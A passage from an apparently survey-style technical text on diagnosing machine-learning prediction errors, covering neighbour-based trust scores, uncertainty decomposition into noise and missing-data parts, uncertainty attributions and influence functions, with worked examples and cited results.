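The scores are identical, so the developer needs the plot to see what is wrong. Store P is unlike any store in the reference data, though its predicted sales match theirs. De Bie and colleagues show a real store like P, with far more floor space and advertising than its neighbours, which scored 0.091 on the scale from 0 to 1. They suggest its true sales are probably higher than predicted. Store Q has close neighbours, but its predicted sales are much higher than theirs. A real case like Q scored 0.120, while a prediction in line with its neighbours scored 0.874.

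The filter in the first step can also produce the result seen for Store P, which looks like a case of sparse sampling. Suppose a training set of 1,000 houses includes 40 farmhouses, all of them among the 100 worst-fitted examples that the filter removes. A new farmhouse then has only ordinary houses as neighbours, so d₁ is large. Collecting more farmhouses would not help if the recorded prices are wrong or the model is too simple. The developer should therefore repeat the neighbour search without the filter before deciding that examples are scarce.

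A large d₂ is more directly linked to error. If ȳ is the neighbours' mean outcome and y is the true outcome, d₂ differs from the true absolute error by at most |y − ȳ|. So if similar stores have similar sales, the prediction for store Q is wrong by about 3.9. The cause could still be either that the model has fitted noise or that it is too simple.

Both measures can fail to detect label noise. In region B, d₁ is small and, with ten neighbours, d₂ is typically about 0.3, so the prediction gets a good score despite its large expected error. The plot would show the wide scatter in the neighbours' outputs, but the filter removes some of it. If the noise is normally distributed, dropping the worst-fitted tenth of the examples removes about 38% of its variance.

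De Bie and colleagues tested the score on 13 data sets with nine models each, or 117 settings. Five of the nine models were tested on data unlike their training data, such as red wines after training on white wines. Two overfitted, meaning they had learned the noise in their training data, and two were too simple or not trained enough. The correlation between the score and the absolute error was negative in every setting and averaged −0.56. A correlation of that size accounts for about 31% of the variation in the errors.

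| Source of error | Models other than trees | Tree-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Test data unlike the training data | −0.52 to −0.63 | −0.39 and −0.44 |
| Overfitting | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Underfitting | −0.68 | −0.47 |

The correlations were weaker for tree-based models because they can only predict values drawn from the training outputs, which keeps d₂ small. De Bie and colleagues found no clear difference between the three sources of error, so the score is useful as a general warning. To diagnose the cause of an error, d₁ and d₂ would need to respond to different causes, but the published correlations are only for the combined score.

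Their user study had 41 participants, all data scientists or analysts at the retailer. Participants first saw three pairs of plots without the scores and chose the more trustworthy prediction in each pair. Between 93% and 98% chose the one with the better score. They then explained in their own words why each of three more predictions was or wasn't trustworthy. For the plot with a large d₁, 83% gave the expected reason, compared with 68% for the plot with a large d₂ and 76% for the trustworthy one.

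The study counted these answers as correct when they matched the method's own assessment, so it shows that analysts can read the plots. It did not test whether they could find the cause of a real error. Most participants (88%) thought the plots would be useful in practice, but only 34% agreed that the plots gave them all the information they needed to judge a prediction.

### Ozone stations and their neighbours

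Stadtler, Betancourt and Roscher (2022), in *Explainable Machine Learning Reveals Capabilities, Redundancy, and Limitations*, went further by assigning each error to a case with its own interpretation. They used a public data set of average ozone levels at more than 5,500 measuring stations around the world. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a small neural network on about 3,300 stations and tested them on 1,110. Both models predicted the ozone level from 31 features of each station's surroundings, such as latitude, altitude and night-time light.

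They used the internal workings of each model to find the training stations most similar to a test station. For the forest, these neighbours are the training stations that end up in the same leaves as the test station, where leaves are the end points at which the trees store their predictions. For the network, they are the training stations that produce the most similar pattern of activity in its units. One Greek station had 40.2 parts per billion (ppb) of ozone, but the forest predicted 27.5. That prediction drew on 122 training stations, compared with 63 for an accurate prediction at a station in Spain. Some of the 122 were as far away as Japan and South Korea, and the influential ones had much lower ozone levels.

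Stadtler and colleagues then checked whether the 11 nearest neighbours were also close in the feature space. They put the features on a common scale and multiplied each by its importance, the average size of its Shapley values. A test station counts as close if its distance to the neighbours is comparable to their distances from one another. A prediction counts as inaccurate if it misses by more than 5 ppb, a cautious estimate of the measurement error. This gives six cases:

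| Case | Test prediction | Predictions for neighbours | Neighbours in feature space | Interpretation | Forest | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-A | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Close | Poorly fitted model | 0 | 0 |
| I-B | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Far | Poorly fitted model and under-represented station | 0 | 0 |
| II-A | Inaccurate | Accurate | Close | Faulty reading or limit of the model | 238 | 246 |
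| II-B | Inaccurate | Accurate | Far | Under-represented station | 5 | 22 |
| III-A | Accurate | Accurate | Close | Sound prediction | 861 | 790 |
| III-B | Accurate | Mixed | Far | Right for the wrong reason | 6 | 52 |

Based on Case II-B, Stadtler and colleagues searched the globe for places with features like those of the under-represented stations and recommended building new stations there. For both models, these places included areas in Greenland and Chile.

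They did not test this advice, but they did test removing the 10% of training stations least similar to any test station. The share of variance explained on the test set fell from 53.0% to 52.3% for the forest and from 49.5% to 47.5% for the network. So those stations added little for this test set, but that does not show how much new stations elsewhere would add. A direct test would be to withhold existing stations of an under-represented kind, then return them to the training set and check whether the error falls.

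Even if the advice is right, following it could remove only 2% of the forest's large errors and 8% of the network's. The benefit could be greater outside the test set, because the test stations come from the same well-covered parts of the world as the training stations. Stadtler and colleagues note that under-represented places become a problem when someone uses the model to map ozone everywhere. They also told a reviewer that only knowledge of atmospheric chemistry could show whether the results were plausible.

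They took the absence of case I as evidence that both models were well fitted, but this evidence is weak because the scheme makes case I unlikely. The forest explains 96% of the variance in its own training data, so its predictions for training neighbours are nearly always accurate. The network explains only 64% and has an RMSE of 3.5 ppb on the training stations. But the scheme averages the errors of 11 neighbours, and if those errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of only 1.1 ppb. The average would exceed 5 ppb only where the network is wrong in the same direction at most of the neighbours. Using errors from cross-validation would make the test fairer.

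Case II-A contains 98% of the forest's large errors and 92% of the network's. These errors could occur because the reading at the test station is faulty, or because the model is missing a feature or cannot fit the relationship. Checking the instrument would help only if the reading is faulty. Stadtler and colleagues think the model is the more likely cause, because the data come from a trustworthy source and it is doubtful that 22% of the readings are wrong. They add that features such as night-time light are only proxies for the chemistry that produces ozone, so relevant features are probably missing. Their argument is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of the data. Comparing a prediction with its neighbours is not enough to distinguish the two causes without repeat readings or further assumptions.

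Many of these stations may not be unusual. The forest's RMSE on the test set was 4.46 ppb. If its errors followed a bell curve with that RMSE and the same spread everywhere, about 26% of them would exceed 5 ppb, and only 22% did. The number of large errors is therefore no reason to look for a special fault at each station.

### Counting the neighbours

The importance-weighted distance comes from a method Meyer and Pebesma proposed in 2021 for maps based on scattered field measurements. The method takes the distance from a new place to the nearest training point in the weighted feature space and divides it by the average distance between training points to get a dissimilarity index. The area of applicability is the part of the map where this index is no higher than the values seen in cross-validation, excluding outliers. Betancourt (2022), in *Latent space, feature space and the global domain*,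 used the method to mark where a global ozone map is reliable.

However, one close neighbour may be a poor basis for a prediction, particularly if its label is noisy. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues therefore count all the training points within the threshold distance (*Estimation of local training data point densities*, 2025). They tested this with a random forest trained on 100 locations from an artificial map of Europe. They had generated the map's output from climate variables, so they knew the true value in each of its 82,405 cells.

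With randomly placed locations, the RMSE was 0.101 over the whole map and 0.044 inside the area of applicability, which covered 90% of the map, so the remaining 10% accounted for about 83% of the total squared error. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) also found that cross-validation estimated a map's true accuracy better when the map was limited to the area of applicability.

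Schumacher and colleagues then used each measure to predict how the error varied within that area. They compared the predicted error with the true one:

| Training locations | Variance explained by distance to nearest point | Variance explained by number of similar points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 57% | 74% |
| Clustered | 40% | 71% |

The count was clearly the better guide, especially for clustered data. On a real map of plant species in South America, it also showed a gap that the distance did not show, because parts of the western Amazon had a training point close by in the feature space but few similar points in total. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes free software that computes both measures.

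The artificial map suited both measures, because its output was a clear function of the climate variables and gaps in the data caused most of the errors. Schumacher and colleagues expect a weaker link where relevant features are missing. They also note that one training point can be enough if there is little noise and the output changes slowly, and that many points do not guarantee accuracy. Regions B and C, with 100 points each, would both look well covered. A low count is therefore a good reason to suspect sparse sampling, while a high count is mainly a reason to check the other causes.

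### What counts as similar

All of these methods depend on how distance between examples is measured. Bilgin and Gunestas (2021) illustrate this with a picture of a cat in *Explaining Inaccurate Predictions of Models through k-Nearest Neighbors*, the source of the scheme that Stadtler and colleagues adapted. The three training images with the most similar pixels showed a deer and two birds. When Bilgin and Gunestas instead compared the features computed inside the neural network, the nearest images were two cats and a deer.

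When there are many features, all distances also become nearly equal, so the nearest example is not much nearer than the others. If p features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the squared distance between two random examples has a mean of 2p and a standard deviation of √(8p). The standard deviation is as large as the mean for two features, but only 10% of the mean for 200.

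For data with more than 15 features, de Bie and colleagues train a small neural network to predict the output, then measure the distance between examples using the ten values in the network's last layer before the output. They found that this worked better than standard ways of compressing the features. The scores were about as good for data sets with 81 and 100 features as for those with fewer.

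Weighting by importance also means that fewer features have much effect on the distance. In the ozone forest, absolute latitude has an importance of 24% and relative altitude 16%. Squared distances depend on the squares of these weights, so if the features are independent and have equal variance, latitude alone contributes about half of the average squared distance, and the top four features together contribute almost 90%.

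The weights can hide the gaps that the method is meant to find. Stadtler and colleagues report that the features with low importance were mainly tropical, boreal and polar climate zones, which are rare in the data. A model can learn little from a feature that is almost always zero, so the feature's weight is also close to zero. A polar station can then appear close to stations in other climates if it resembles them in the features that the model uses. This could be one reason so few stations counted as under-represented.

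Rasouli and Yu (2021), in *Explainable Debugger for Black-box Machine Learning Models*, look for neighbours in the training data with similar Shapley values instead of similar features. For each wrong prediction, they flipped the labels of all the neighbours, retrained the model and checked whether the prediction changed. They tested this with 2,000 neighbours on a model that predicts income from census data. The prediction changed in 98% of trials when they chose the neighbours by Shapley values, and in 55% when they chose them by feature values. Neighbours chosen by Shapley values had more effect on the prediction, but flipping 2,000 labels at once does not show that any of them was wrong.

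The nearest neighbours may not be the training examples that affect a prediction most. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) removed the nearest neighbours and retrained the model, and found no trend between the number removed and the change in the prediction. Influence methods try to find the examples that affect the prediction most without relying on similarity.

The best similarity measure for justifying a prediction may be a bad one for investigating an error. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 measures. One test checked whether the most similar training example belonged to the class that the model had predicted. It did 62% of the time when similarity was measured by distance between raw inputs, 88% with distance in the network's last hidden layer, and 99.6% with the best measure. That measure compares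 the directions in which training on each of the two examples would change the model's parameters, using the predicted class as the new example's label.

Suppose the model classifies a cat as a dog because somebody labelled several similar cats as dogs. The best measure will almost always return an example labelled "dog", which may be either a mislabelled cat or a real dog. It is unlikely to return the correctly labelled cats that contradict the prediction. A developer who suspects contradictory labels should therefore also search with a distance that uses neither the labels nor the model's prediction.

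## Separating uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to missing data

Similar training examples can show that a region has too few examples or contradictory labels, but someone has to look at them and judge. Supporters of uncertainty estimates hope to make that judgement unnecessary by having the model report its aleatoric uncertainty (due to noise) and epistemic uncertainty (due to missing data) separately. A developer should then be able to tell whether to clean the labels or collect more examples.

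*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) recommends a different response to each kind of uncertainty. Suppose a classifier reads the restaurant review "The waiter was efficient, I suppose" and gives a 60% probability that the reviewer liked the service. The uncertainty may be epistemic, because the classifier saw few phrases like "I suppose" in training, in which case more examples would help. Or it may be aleatoric, because the reviewer had mixed feelings and careful annotators would disagree about the label however much data the classifier had. The paper recommends collecting data where epistemic uncertainty is high and sending inputs with high aleatoric uncertainty to a human reviewer. If both are high, it recommends that the model give no answer.

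Supporters differ on how to improve a model in a region with high aleatoric uncertainty. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) recommends cleaner labels or more informative features. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) suggests more features or a more flexible model. A more flexible model would help only if the estimate counts some of the model's misfit as aleatoric uncertainty.

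### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

The usual way to separate the two uncertainties in a classifier is to compare the members of an ensemble. These can be separately trained networks, the trees of a random forest, or repeated runs of one network with some of its units switched off at random. For a yes-or-no question, the entropy of a prediction p is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

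It is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. If M members predict p₁ to p_M and their average is p̄, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members, and the epistemic part measures how much they disagree. Here are two ensembles with two members each:

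| Members' predictions | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Both ensembles give a probability of 50%. In the top row, each member predicts about 50%, as it would after training on many similar examples with evenly divided labels. In the bottom row, some members predict a fairly high probability and others a fairly low one. This often happens when there are few training examples nearby and the members generalize differently from the rest of the data.

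In a simple case, the split works exactly as its supporters hope. Suppose each member sees its own n labels from a region and predicts the share that are "yes". If the true probability is p, the predictions have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, show that the epistemic part is approximately half the variance of each class's predicted probability divided by its mean, summed over the classes. With two classes, this gives

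$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{1-p}\right) = \frac{1}{2n}$$

The noise level cancels out, so with 50 labels the epistemic part is about 0.01 nats whether the true probability is 0.5 or 0.8. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) With 500 labels, the epistemic part is about 0.001 nats.

When the model predicts a number and the variance of the ensemble members' predictions measures their disagreement, noise doesn't cancel out of that measure. The average of n readings with noise variance σ² has a variance of σ²/n, so noisier readings increase disagreement, as does having fewer of them. A region with twenty examples and a noise variance of 10 produces the same disagreement as a region with two examples and a noise variance of 1. A developer who sees only the disagreement can't tell which region needs more examples and which needs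 better readings.

### Comparing two estimates of a prediction's variance

Nodet and George address this problem by estimating the variance of a prediction in two ways and comparing the results. Let aᵢ be the amount by which the prediction at x changes when the label of training example i rises by one unit. The two estimates are

$$\text{Ho}(x) = \hat\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^2, \qquad \text{HeC3}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^2\,\hat u_i^2, \qquad \hat u_i = \frac{\hat e_i}{1-h_i}$$

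Ho assumes that the noise level is the same for all inputs and estimates it as σ̂², the average squared residual over the whole training set. In a linear model without regularization, the sum of the squared aᵢ is the leverage of x, so Ho equals the leverage times σ̂².

HeC3 gives each training example its own noise level. It uses the leave-one-out residual ûᵢ, the gap between example i's label and the prediction of a model trained on all the other examples. In a linear model, ûᵢ = êᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where êᵢ is the example's residual and hᵢ is its leverage, so no retraining is needed. If aᵢ is the weight of example i's label in the prediction at x, then aᵢûᵢ is the change in that prediction when example i is left out. HeC3 adds up the squares of these changes. Statisticians have used the same correction for linear models, under the name HC3, since 1985.

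Suppose a model sorts houses into groups and predicts the mean price of each group, and the average squared residual over the whole data set is 1. In a group of n houses, each label has a weight of 1/n. Ho is then 1/n, and HeC3 is on average the group's noise variance divided by n − 1:

| Group | Examples | Noise variance | Ho | HeC3 | HeC3/Ho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
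| Noisy | 100 | 9 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 9.1 |
| Sparse | 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 1.3 |

A high HeC3 with a low Ho suggests noisy labels, while high values of both suggest missing data. The ratio HeC3/Ho shows whether the training examples that matter most for a prediction have larger leave-one-out residuals than average. Misfit enlarges those residuals, as noise does, so the ratio would not distinguish region B from region C.

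HeC3 can also fail where data are sparsest. In region A, both training points have a leverage of 1 and a residual of zero, so the formula for ûᵢ gives 0/0. Removing either point would leave too little data to fit a line.

### Applying the estimates to neural networks

Neural networks have no simple formula for how a training label affects a prediction. Nodet and George therefore replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. A small change in the parameters changes the output by roughly that change multiplied by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each parameter. They treat the gradient as the input features of a linear model and use it in the formulas for Ho and HeC3. Earlier experiments found that, after a short initial phase, networks train approximately like such a linear model.

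The calculation involves a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. A single layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about a million weights, so its part of the matrix has about a trillion entries. Nodet and George use an approximation called EKFAC, which ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part from two smaller matrices, which have about a million entries each in this example.

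The approximation can produce leverages outside the possible range of 0 to 1, so Nodet and George limit them to between 0 and 0.9999. At the upper limit, the formula multiplies the example's residual by 10,000, so a few such examples could dominate HeC3.

Nodet and George first tested the estimates on a curve with one input, where they could draw 100 new training sets and measure how much the predictions varied. When they added noise around x = 0, HeC3 followed the true variance closely, while Ho was too low there and too high elsewhere. They then kept the noise constant and made examples rare around x = 0 instead. HeC3 was again accurate, and Ho was far too low.

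This last result makes the ratio harder to interpret, because a sparse region had a high HeC3 and a low Ho without any extra noise. New training sets differ in their inputs as well as their labels, and leaving out an example removes both. Nodet and George acknowledge that HeC3 mixes the two effects and want to separate them in future work.

The estimates were plausible on Californian house prices. Ho was high in areas with few districts and in areas with only poor districts, which were under-represented in the training data. HeC3 was high in densely covered areas where house values varied widely.

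### Planted noise and missing groups

Nodet and George then introduced faults into two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). They merged the ten original classes at random into two, so the model only had to choose between two classes. They gave random labels to all the training images from one original class and removed another original class from the training data. In one run, the trousers had random labels and the bags were missing.

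They measured how well each estimate found the planted groups with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random image from the planted group scores higher than a random image from outside it. Suppose two noisy images have ratios of 5 and 2, and three other images have ratios of 1, 1.5 and 3. Matching each noisy image with each of the others gives six pairs. The noisy image has the higher ratio in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

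| Planted fault | Data | Ho | HeC3 | HeC3/Ho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Fashion-MNIST | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Random labels | MNIST | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Missing group | Fashion-MNIST | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Missing group | MNIST | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The ratio identified the noisy groups almost perfectly. The test was easy, because random labels are the strongest noise possible for a yes-or-no question. The result is still good evidence that a very high ratio indicates noisy labels when the model can fit the true relationship.

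The missing groups were much harder to find. The ratio should be close to normal where data are missing, so it was not meant to find them. Ho was meant to, but it ranked the noisy groups about as highly as the missing ones. A high Ho is therefore weak evidence of sparse sampling unless the ratio is also low, and Nodet and George do not give an AUROC for that combination. The results for missing groups in Fashion-MNIST also varied a lot between the five runs, by about 0.2 either way.

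Regularization may be part of the reason. Let s be the sum of the squared values of one feature over the training set, and let λ be the strength of the regularization. If the features are uncorrelated, this feature's contribution to Ho is proportional to

$$\frac{s}{(s+\lambda)^2}$$

With λ = 1, this variance rises from about 0.01 at s = 100 to 0.25 at s = 1 as data become scarcer, then falls to about 0.01 at s = 0.01 and to zero if the feature never occurs in training. With so little data, the regularization determines the prediction, which hardly changes from one training set to another. The prediction may be badly wrong, but the error is bias, and Ho and HeC3 estimate only variance.

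Nodet and George also tested whether the estimates predict which repair will work. They continued training the model with either the noisy labels corrected or the missing group added, and counted a test image as improved if its prediction went from wrong to right. The ratio predicted improvement from cleaning with an AUROC of 0.94 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.91 on MNIST. (The paper's table inverts the ratio, but the values make sense only for HeC3/Ho.) For adding data, the AUROC was 0.70 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.73 on MNIST.

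Images with a high ratio were therefore more likely than others to improve under either repair. This is partly because only wrong predictions can improve, so any score that detects errors will do fairly well on this test. A more useful test would consider only the wrong predictions and measure how often the estimates indicate the repair that works.

Ho and HeC3 take little compute because they need only one trained model. Nodet and George compared them with an ensemble of ten networks at detecting wrong predictions on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For one type of network, the AUROC was 0.85 for Ho, 0.86 for HeC3 and 0.88 for the ensemble. For another, it was 0.75 for both estimates and 0.80 for the ensemble. That ensemble took hours to train, while the estimates took minutes.

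### Injecting noise to see whether the estimates stay apart

If the two uncertainties are separate, injected label noise should raise the aleatoric estimate without changing the epistemic one, and more data should lower the epistemic estimate. In *JANUS* (2026), epistemic uncertainty fell by 47% as the training set grew from 40% to 100% of a small wine data set. In an iris data set, giving one region 50% label noise raised the aleatoric uncertainty there by 190%. These figures do not show whether the noise also changed the epistemic estimate or the extra data also changed the aleatoric one.

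Toure and Stephens tested this by replacing between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random and measuring both uncertainties on test images. They used Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over their parameters, so samples from that distribution can serve as ensemble members. They divided the percentage change in epistemic uncertainty by the percentage change in aleatoric uncertainty and reported the absolute value. A value of 0 means that the noise had no effect on the epistemic estimate, and a value of 1 means that both estimates changed by the same percentage. They regard values above 0.3 as substantial contamination.

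| Labels replaced | Fashion-MNIST, whole network trained | CIFAR-10, whole network trained | CIFAR-10, only the last part trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.83 |
| 30% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

Toure and Stephens could separate the two kinds of uncertainty when they trained the whole network, but not when they froze the parameters of an existing image network and trained only a Bayesian part on top. They think this is because nobody had trained the frozen part to give useful estimates of uncertainty. Many developers start from an existing network to save time and data. If they freeze it, label noise could easily look like missing data, and they would then collect more examples with equally noisy labels.

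Even the good results are averages over all test images, with noise spread evenly across the classes. To diagnose a weak region, a developer needs estimates that distinguish one input from another. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this by swapping up to 50% of the cat and dog labels in CIFAR-10. As expected, the noise mainly raised aleatoric uncertainty and lowered accuracy. But at every noise level, images with higher aleatoric uncertainty also tended to have higher epistemic uncertainty, and this relationship hardly changed as noise increased.

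Such a correlation can be correct, since a blurred photograph, for example, may be both hard to label and unlike most of the training images. Toure and Stephens cite a 2026 proof by de Jong and colleagues that the two estimates must be correlated if they are valid. Because of this correlation, both estimates will often be high in a weak region, so a developer should check whether the epistemic estimate is unusually high for inputs with that much aleatoric uncertainty.

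Mukherjee and colleagues try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by estimating them with different parts of the model. The epistemic estimate is the disagreement between five small predictors that share a frozen language model. The aleatoric estimate comes from a separate output, trained on how much human annotators disagreed about each text. On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.74 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown", compared with 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble. Its correlation with annotator disagreement was 0.41 for toxic posts and only 0.18 for emotions.

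The improvement probably comes more from the annotators than from the model's design. Labels from several people for the same text are replicates, so they measure label noise directly, but most data sets have only one label per input. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the estimates cannot merge because they come from different parameters, but different parameters can still respond to the same cause. An unusual phrase might make the five predictors disagree and also lead the separate output to predict annotator disagreement. The epistemic estimate correlated only weakly with errors on the reviews (0.25).

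### Which features make a model uncertain

A developer who knows that predictions for a group of houses are uncertain next needs to find out which features are responsible. Ordinary feature attributions can miss them completely. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two independent features, X and Z, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The output is normally distributed with mean X and standard deviation Z. Attributing the prediction to the features gives X all the credit and Z none, although Z alone determines how noisy the output is.

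Watson and colleagues instead compute Shapley values for the entropy of the output. In their experiments, v(S) is the average entropy over inputs that share this input's values for the features in S:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big]$$

The Shapley values then add up to the difference between the entropy at this input and the average entropy. In their example, the entropy at Z = z is ln z plus a constant, and the average of ln z is −1, so the Shapley value of Z is ln z + 1. This is 0.89 nats at z = 0.9, where the output is noisier than average, and −1.30 nats at z = 0.1. The Shapley value of X is zero everywhere.

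A developer can attribute the aleatoric and epistemic parts separately by replacing H with either one. For example, if the aleatoric uncertainty of some house prices comes mainly from which agency recorded the sale, the developer would check that agency's records. If the epistemic uncertainty comes mainly from floor area, the developer would look for data on more houses of that size. This method can also be used on inputs whose true outputs are not yet known, whereas attributing the model's loss requires those outputs.

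Watson and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with ten features, five of which determined the mean of the output and the other five its noise. They trained one model to predict the output and another to predict the squared residuals. The Shapley values for noise were close to zero for the five features that affected only the mean, and vice versa. When they added a little random noise to one feature of the test examples in four real data sets, the method attributed the extra uncertainty to that feature.

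These tests show that the attributions identify the features that drive an uncertainty estimate, but the attributions cannot correct the estimate. If the first model had been too simple, the features that caused its poor fit would have appeared to be sources of noise.

*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin et al., 2026) extends the method to models that predict several outputs, such as the temperature at noon and at 1 p.m. The extended method attributes the entropy of each output on its own, of each output given the earlier ones, and of all the outputs together. Attributing only the entropy of each output on its own misses features that affect only how the outputs vary together. Suppose a feature raises the correlation between two normally distributed temperatures from 0 to 0.8 without changing the variance of either. The joint entropy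 falls by −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or 0.51 nats, but the entropy of each temperature stays the same, so the feature gets an attribution of zero for both.

A different approach is to look for a small change to the input that would make the model more certain. CLUE, a 2021 method for Bayesian neural networks, does this by generating an input that is as similar as possible to the original but has low uncertainty. If the model is uncertain about a handwritten digit, CLUE might close a gap in a loop, which suggests that the gap caused the uncertainty.

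However, the pixels that differ between the two images may not matter most. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, found that attributions based on simply comparing the images performed poorly. They instead generate a series of realistic images that leads from the certain version to the original, and add up how much each pixel changes the entropy along the way. The resulting attributions account for nearly all of the entropy. A simpler attribution method had already highlighted a leash and a human hand as sources of uncertainty in a photograph from a data set of cats and dogs.

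A change that makes the model more certain does not show why it was uncertain, just as the ranges of reasonable values did not show the cause of an error. To tell missing data from noise, the developer would have to search for a change that lowers only the epistemic uncertainty. The result would again depend on whether epistemic uncertainty had been correctly separated from uncertainty due to noise.

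### Feature attributions where data are sparse

Zhu and colleagues argue that developers should not use feature attributions where epistemic uncertainty is high. An attribution describes the model, and where there is little data, the model's behaviour depends heavily on which examples were in the training set. In such cases, they propose instead telling the user that the model lacks training data, which they regard as itself an explanation.

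Region A shows how unstable an attribution can be. The Shapley value of a straight-line model's only feature is the slope multiplied by the input's distance from the mean, and the test point's distance is 1.5. The fitted slope has a variance of σ²/Sxx = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the true slope is 1, the correct Shapley value is 1.5, but the fitted value has a standard deviation of 0.95. With 100 points spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation would be about 0.23.

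Attributions can be unreliable even when the prediction is certain. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, prove that uncertainty about a Shapley value differs from the Shapley value of the uncertainty. Suppose larger houses in the training data always have more rooms. The data can then determine the price of a typical house without determining how much of it to attribute to floor area and how much to rooms. Any increase in one feature's share reduces the other's by the same amount, so the prediction has no variance to attribute even though both Shapley values are uncertain. Rejecting attributions only where predictions have high epistemic uncertainty would miss this case.

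Zhu and colleagues tested the stability of attributions on ten small data sets. For each test input, they measured how much the Shapley values changed when the input changed slightly. Attributions were mostly less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was higher, so they recommend explaining such inputs with a nearby training example from another class instead of attributions. They then removed the 30% of test inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty. With uncertainty estimates based on nearest neighbours, the correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and instability rose in eight data sets and stayed the same in two. With estimates from the entropy split, the correlation rose in only four and fell in five.

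These correlations do not directly test whether attributions are worse where epistemic uncertainty is high. Zhu and colleagues support that claim with the theoretical argument and individual examples. One example is the sample with the highest epistemic uncertainty in a data set about types of glass. The attribution ranked barium content and refractive index as the sample's most important features, but a plot of the two showed that the sample was far from the training data. The argument is sound for such outliers, but it is unclear how high epistemic uncertainty has to be before an attribution does more harm than good.

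Watson and colleagues warn that attributions of uncertainty also need caution when the method evaluates a model on combinations of features unlike those in the data. However, a developer needs to know what kind of data to collect, not only that the model lacks data. The plot for the glass sample showed which combination of barium content and refractive index was missing from the training set.

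## Tracing errors to training examples and how they were learned

A plot can sometimes show what kind of data is missing, but most errors have no such visible cause. Some researchers therefore start from the training examples, reasoning that a model's mistakes come from its training data and that an explanation should identify the examples responsible for an error and what is wrong with them. To find those examples, they estimate how much each one contributed to the error, or they record when the model learned each one and how easily it forgot it.

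### Estimating influence

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the loss changes. With a million examples, that takes a million training runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual substitute, a method from robust statistics that estimates the effect of a very small change in an example's weight. The standard formula, which Koh and Liang brought to machine learning in 2017, is

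$$I(z', z) = \nabla_\theta L(z';\theta)^\top\, H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)$$

Here z′ is a training example, z is a test example, L is the loss and θ are the trained parameters. Each gradient ∇L measures how the loss on one example changes with small changes in the parameters. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Its inverse gives more weight to directions where the training loss is flat, because removing an example moves the parameters further in those directions.

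Dividing I by the number of training examples estimates how much the test loss would change if z′ were removed. A negative value means the loss would fall, so the example was harmful.

Suppose a model predicts the price of a certain kind of house as the mean of 100 recorded prices. Ninety-nine of them average 200 (in thousands), but a clerk mistyped the other as 300, so the prediction is 201. A test house sold for 190. If the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian is 1, the test gradient is 201 − 190 = 11, and the gradient for the wrong entry is 201 − 300 = −99. The estimated change in the test loss from removing that entry is 11 × (−99)/100, or about −10.9. Actually removing it would lower the prediction to 200 and the loss from 60.5 to 50, a change of −10.5.

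The influence estimate is less accurate for examples with high leverage. By the leave-one-out formula behind HeC3, removing example i changes a linear model's prediction by −aᵢêᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), with weight aᵢ, residual êᵢ and leverage hᵢ as before. The influence formula omits the division by 1 − hᵢ, so its estimate is 2% too small at a leverage of 0.02 and 90% too small at 0.9. In region A, both residuals are zero, so the formula gives both training points an influence of zero, although the fit depends entirely on them.

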